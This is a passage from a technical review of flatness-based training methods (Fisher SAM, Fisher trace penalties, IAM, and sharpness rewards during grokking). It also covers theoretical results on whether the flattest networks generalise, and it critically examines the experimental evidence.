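On CIFAR-100, Fisher SAM matched or beat SAM on all eight architectures, by up to 1.7 percentage points. For the largest WideResNet, both reached 85.60% accuracy, compared with 83.47% for ordinary training. On ImageNet, three extra passes through the training data raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 81.94% to 82.17% with Fisher SAM and to 81.99% with SAM. Kim, Li and colleagues searched for the best settings for Fisher SAM but took SAM's settings from earlier papers. For most architectures on CIFAR-10, this resulted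 in a radius of 0.1 for Fisher SAM and 0.05 for SAM. Part of Fisher SAM's small advantage could therefore come from tuning, so the advantage is weak evidence that the geometry of F matters.

### Penalising the trace of F

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, penalise F directly. They wanted to explain why networks trained with a small learning rate often generalise poorly. In a WideResNet trained on TinyImageNet, a learning rate of 0.001 led to a sharp early rise in the trace of F and to strong overfitting. A rate of 0.0316 avoided both. In larger comparisons, a high trace after two to seven passes through the data went with low final test accuracy. The runs in each comparison differed in learning rate or batch size, so this evidence is only correlational.

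To test the effect of the trace itself, they added a penalty. For each input xᵢ in a batch of B examples, they drew a label from the model's own predictions and computed the loss gradient gᵢ for that label. The penalty is

α ‖ (1/B) Σ gᵢ ‖².

When labels are drawn from the model, the gradient averages to zero for every input, so the cross terms between examples also average to zero and the average value of the penalty is α tr(F)/B. The penalty's gradient was updated only every ten steps to reduce computation.

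They then trained networks with a learning rate 10 to 30 times smaller than the best one. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-100, the low rate reduced test accuracy from 45.86% to 36.86%, and adding the penalty raised it to 49.87%. They also tried the same penalty with labels drawn uniformly at random instead of from the model. The table gives the test accuracies.

| Network and data | Best learning rate, no penalty | Low rate, penalty on F | Low rate, random-label penalty |
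|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, TinyImageNet | 54.67% | 56.73% | 55.41% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 66.09% | 66.41% | 66.39% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 45.86% | 49.87% | 48.26% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 53.96% | 57.05% | 58.15% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 76.94% | 79.66% | 79.76% |

Both penalties more than made up for the low learning rate. The Fisher penalty also helped in four of five settings with the best learning rate and data augmentation. But the random-label penalty worked about as well, although it equals the Fisher penalty only when the predictions are close to uniform, as they may be early in training. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on penalising F throughout training.

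Jastrzębski and colleagues also found that final accuracy was significantly worse when they introduced the penalty late than when they introduced it early. In another experiment, they trained one network with strong regularisation and another with weak regularisation for 20 passes, then continued each in eight separate runs with weak regularisation. The runs that began with a low trace tended to end in flatter minima. Early training can therefore affect how flat the final solution is, although all sixteen runs started from only two networks.

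They propose that the penalty works by limiting memorisation. When they randomised 25% of the training labels in CIFAR-100, the mislabelled examples had larger gradients than the others, and the penalty slowed learning more on these examples than on the rest. It raised VGG-11's test accuracy from 41.74% to 60.18%, compared with 52.31% for mixup. A network that learns fewer wrong labels should generalise better whatever the shape of its minimum, so the flatter minimum could be a by-product of slower memorisation rather than the reason for the improvement.

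### Using unlabelled data

Inconsistency-aware minimisation (IAM) is closer to the original definition of F. Kim and colleagues, a different group from the one behind Fisher SAM, define the local inconsistency of a network as the largest average KL divergence that a step of length ρ can cause:

S = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of average KL(p(y|x;θ)‖p(y|x;θ+δ)).

For small ρ, this is about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of F. Like F, it needs no labels.

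The gradient of the divergence with respect to δ is zero at δ = 0, so the algorithm starts from a small random step δ₀. It computes the gradient there, which is about Fδ₀, and rescales it to length ρ to get the new step. Multiplying by F amplifies the components along sharp directions, so repeating this brings the step closer to the top eigenvector of F. During training, Kim and colleagues usually do this only once per batch. One version, IAM-D, adds β times the resulting divergence to the training loss. Another, IAM-S, computes the loss gradient at the perturbed weights, as SAM does.

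With all labels available, IAM's results were similar to SAM's. On CIFAR-100, the test error was 19.17% with ordinary training, 17.63% with SAM, 17.16% with IAM-D and 16.82% with IAM-S. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the errors were 22.66%, 21.80%, 21.36% and 21.72% respectively. SAM perturbs the weights along the loss gradient and IAM perturbs them along sharp directions of F, so their similar gains are some evidence that robustness to weight changes is useful.

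IAM had a larger advantage when few labels were available, because it could also use the unlabelled images:

| Data and method | Test error |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels: ordinary training | 22.45% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels: SAM | 19.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels: IAM-D | 15.07% |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 labels: FixMatch | 32.84% |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 labels: FixMatch with IAM-D | 28.95% |

The comparison with SAM doesn't separate the effect of flatness from that of extra data, because SAM used only the labelled images. The comparison with FixMatch, an established method for learning from partly labelled data, is fairer because FixMatch also uses the unlabelled images. Even so, flatness may not be the reason for the gain over FixMatch. F shrinks as predictions become more confident, so a network can reduce its local inconsistency by becoming more certain about the unlabelled images. Encouraging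 such certainty is already a known technique for learning from unlabelled data.

Kim and colleagues also derive a generalisation bound that contains the largest eigenvalue of F. But the bound includes a term of size Cd^(3/2)ρ³/6, where d is the number of weights and C is a constant. With a million weights and ρ = 0.1, the term is about 170,000 times C, so the bound is useless at the radii they use unless C is extremely small.

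### Penalising flatness during grokking

If flatness causes good generalisation, preventing it should make generalisation worse. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, after studying grokking in a small transformer that learned modular arithmetic. They measured relative flatness, a measure of curvature scaled by the size of the weights. The solution was sharp while the network was memorising its training data, and became much flatter at about the time the network began to generalise.

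One study compared flatness with neural collapse, in which a network's internal features for each class cluster tightly around their mean. The clustering began during memorisation, before the network generalised. Training an image classifier with a term that discouraged clustering didn't reduce its validation accuracy.

Han and colleagues found that discouraging flatness reduced accuracy. They subtracted a multiple of a sharpness measure from the training loss, so that training rewarded sharp solutions. A ResNet on CIFAR-10 still classified almost all its training images correctly, but its validation accuracy was about 60% instead of 78%. For a vision transformer on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, validation accuracy was about 38% instead of 43%. When they removed the reward, accuracy recovered to the level of ordinary training. They describe this recovery as delayed generalisation similar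 to grokking, and conclude that relative flatness is necessary, or at least potentially necessary, for generalisation.

Opazo later showed that their training term doesn't depend only on the network's predictions. For one example, the term is

‖W‖² ‖h‖² (1 − Σp²),

where W contains the last layer's weights, h is the vector of features that enters this layer, and the sum runs over the squared class probabilities. It is an upper bound on relative flatness. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes neither the predictions nor the exact relative flatness, but it can make ‖W‖² arbitrarily large. For example, take two classes with weights −1 and 1 and a single feature equal to 1. The bound is 0.42. Adding 10 to both weights raises it to 42.4 without changing either probability.

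The correction subtracts the average class weight vector from each class weight vector before computing ‖W‖². This gives the smallest bound that any shift can give, and neither the bound nor its gradient then depends on the shift. The correction removes only this symmetry and doesn't make the bound tight. In networks trained on modular addition, the corrected bound was still 103 to 108 times the exact relative flatness.

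To test whether the shift affects training, Opazo made 45 pairs of networks that had the same predictions but whose uncorrected terms differed by a factor of 100. After one training step with the uncorrected term, the two networks in every pair made different predictions. With the corrected term, their predictions still matched apart from rounding errors. Such large shifts are artificial. In five ordinary ResNets, the uncorrected term was at most 12% larger than the corrected one, and weight decay reduced the difference. But rewarding sharpness makes the shared part of the weights grow, because that growth raises the reward without changing the predictions.

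Opazo's longer runs on CIFAR-10 confirm that the uncorrected reward suppresses generalisation and that the effect is reversible. Test accuracy averaged 10.6 percentage points below that of ordinary training, and rose by 11.9 points after the reward was gone. The evidence was less consistent for a selective delay, in which a network memorises its training data first and generalises only later. Three runs memorised the data without the required ten-point gap in test accuracy, and two had the gap without memorising. Both conditions were met by one run in five with one corrected version of the reward, and by two in five with another. In modular addition, none of the runs that Opazo saw begin to generalise showed the required delay of 3,000 steps. Opazo concludes that the experiments leave open whether flatness is necessary.

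The recovery is also hard to attribute to flatness alone. When Han and colleagues removed the reward on CIFAR-10, they also raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, started lowering it on a schedule and added weight decay. Opazo's runs also included optimiser changes at the same point. These changes could have improved generalisation themselves.

The reward may also have worked mainly by keeping the networks uncertain. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Han and colleagues fixed the length of h at 1 and capped that of W at 50. With ten classes, the term can't exceed 50² × 0.9 = 2,250. It was 2,210 just before they removed the reward, so the network must have been very uncertain even about training images it classified correctly. With the coefficient of 0.01, the reward was about 22 nats per image, while uniform guessing gives a log loss of only 2.3 nats. The experiment therefore didn't compare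 a sharp minimum with a flat one at the same training loss.

Relative flatness also can't be strictly necessary for accurate classification. In the two-weight model, the measure is (ab)²p(1−p), and higher values mean a sharper minimum. It is 0.43 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.048 at 0.999, so a classifier that is always right with a confidence of 0.9 is about nine times as sharp as an equally accurate one with a confidence of 0.999. Han and colleagues acknowledge that encouraging flatness beyond ordinary training doesn't substantially improve generalisation. They take this as a sign that stochastic gradient descent already favours flat minima.

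### When the flattest solution generalises

Proofs about all solutions that fit the data can separate the effects of flatness from those of the training algorithm. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, study a simple classification task. An input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and its label is the product of the first two. They train ReLU networks with one hidden layer using squared error, and define sharpness as the trace of the Hessian.

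Without bias terms, every flattest network that fits the training data generalises, provided the number of examples n is at least of order d log d. Its expected squared error is at most of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. The proof shows that a small trace limits the size of the weights, which limits how complex a function the network can compute.

Adding biases to the hidden units breaks this guarantee. For each training input xᵢ, a hidden unit can compute

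ReLU(xᵢ·x − (d − 1)).

This equals 1 at xᵢ and 0 at every other input, because the inner product of two different inputs is at most d − 2. A network with one such unit for each of the n training examples memorises their labels and outputs 0 everywhere else. With suitably scaled weights, it has the smallest possible trace. Its error rate is 1 − n/2^d, or almost 100% for 100 examples with d = 30, since an output of 0 counts as an error. Another network with the same minimal trace classifies every input correctly. The trace can't be used to tell the two networks apart, because it depends only on how a network's output changes at the training inputs.

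Wen and colleagues also compare two simplified normalisation layers. With their version of batch normalisation, all solutions close to the flattest generalise if the training set meets a strong condition on which input combinations it contains. With their version of layer normalisation, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, yet SAM found ones that generalised well. SAM must therefore favour good solutions for some reason besides their flatness. For networks with biases and no normalisation, Wen and colleagues write in their overview that SAM fails to generalise, but in the heading of the relevant section they write that it finds the generalising solution.

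Whether flatness improves generalisation also depends on the number of inputs. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer at minima where gradient descent is stable. Stability limits how sharp these minima can be, and the limit is stricter at higher learning rates. The "curse of dimensionality" means that the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

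The paper connects the problem to "neural shattering", in which hidden units respond to only a small part of the data. Curvature is an average over the training examples, so a unit that responds to 1% of them can have an output weight ten times as large as one that responds to all of them and still add about the same amount to the curvature. In an experiment with five inputs, raising the learning rate made more units respond to only a few examples and increased the weights of the units that remained active. A stronger limit on sharpness can therefore lead to a less regular function.

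*Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) gives a more favourable result for labels that depend on only a few directions in the input space. The inputs are Gaussian, there are as many examples as input dimensions, and the networks have one hidden layer with at least twice as many units as there are examples. The hidden units have no biases and use a ReLU or a similar function for which rescaling is a symmetry.

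For each network that fits the data, they find the smallest trace that rescaling can achieve. They prove that in one class of networks, whose hidden weights are poorly aligned with the relevant directions, this trace is at least of order √n times the lowest possible for ReLU units, where n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, that is a factor of about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, so rescaling can't make these poor solutions the flattest. They also prove that any solution whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum has a low loss on new data. This second theorem doesn't cover solutions that are only fairly flat.

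The second theorem requires almost noiseless labels. If the width is proportional to n, the standard deviation of the noise must shrink slightly faster than 1/n, and a small network must approximate the true function to similar accuracy. In the paper's experiments, the flattest solution always generalised when the labels depended on several directions. With a single direction, it generalised for every activation function except ReLU.

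Vardhan and colleagues argue that Wen and colleagues' counterexample doesn't apply to Gaussian data, because the counterexample requires every training input to be a corner of the smallest convex region that contains them all. But Gaussian inputs almost surely meet this requirement when there are no more examples than dimensions.

Memorisation is possible even without biases. Take the training inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label 1, and the network

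f(u, v) = ReLU(u − Tv) + ReLU(v − Tu), with T ≥ 0.

It fits both labels for any T. If the loss is half the squared error, the trace is 2, the lowest possible for these data. But the output at (1, −1) is 1 + T, which can be arbitrarily large. The same construction works for n Gaussian inputs in n dimensions, because they are almost surely linearly independent. Vardhan and colleagues' formula for the minimum trace is accurate if each hidden unit responds to a typical share of the training inputs, but not if each unit responds to a single example. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover networks that memorise in this way.
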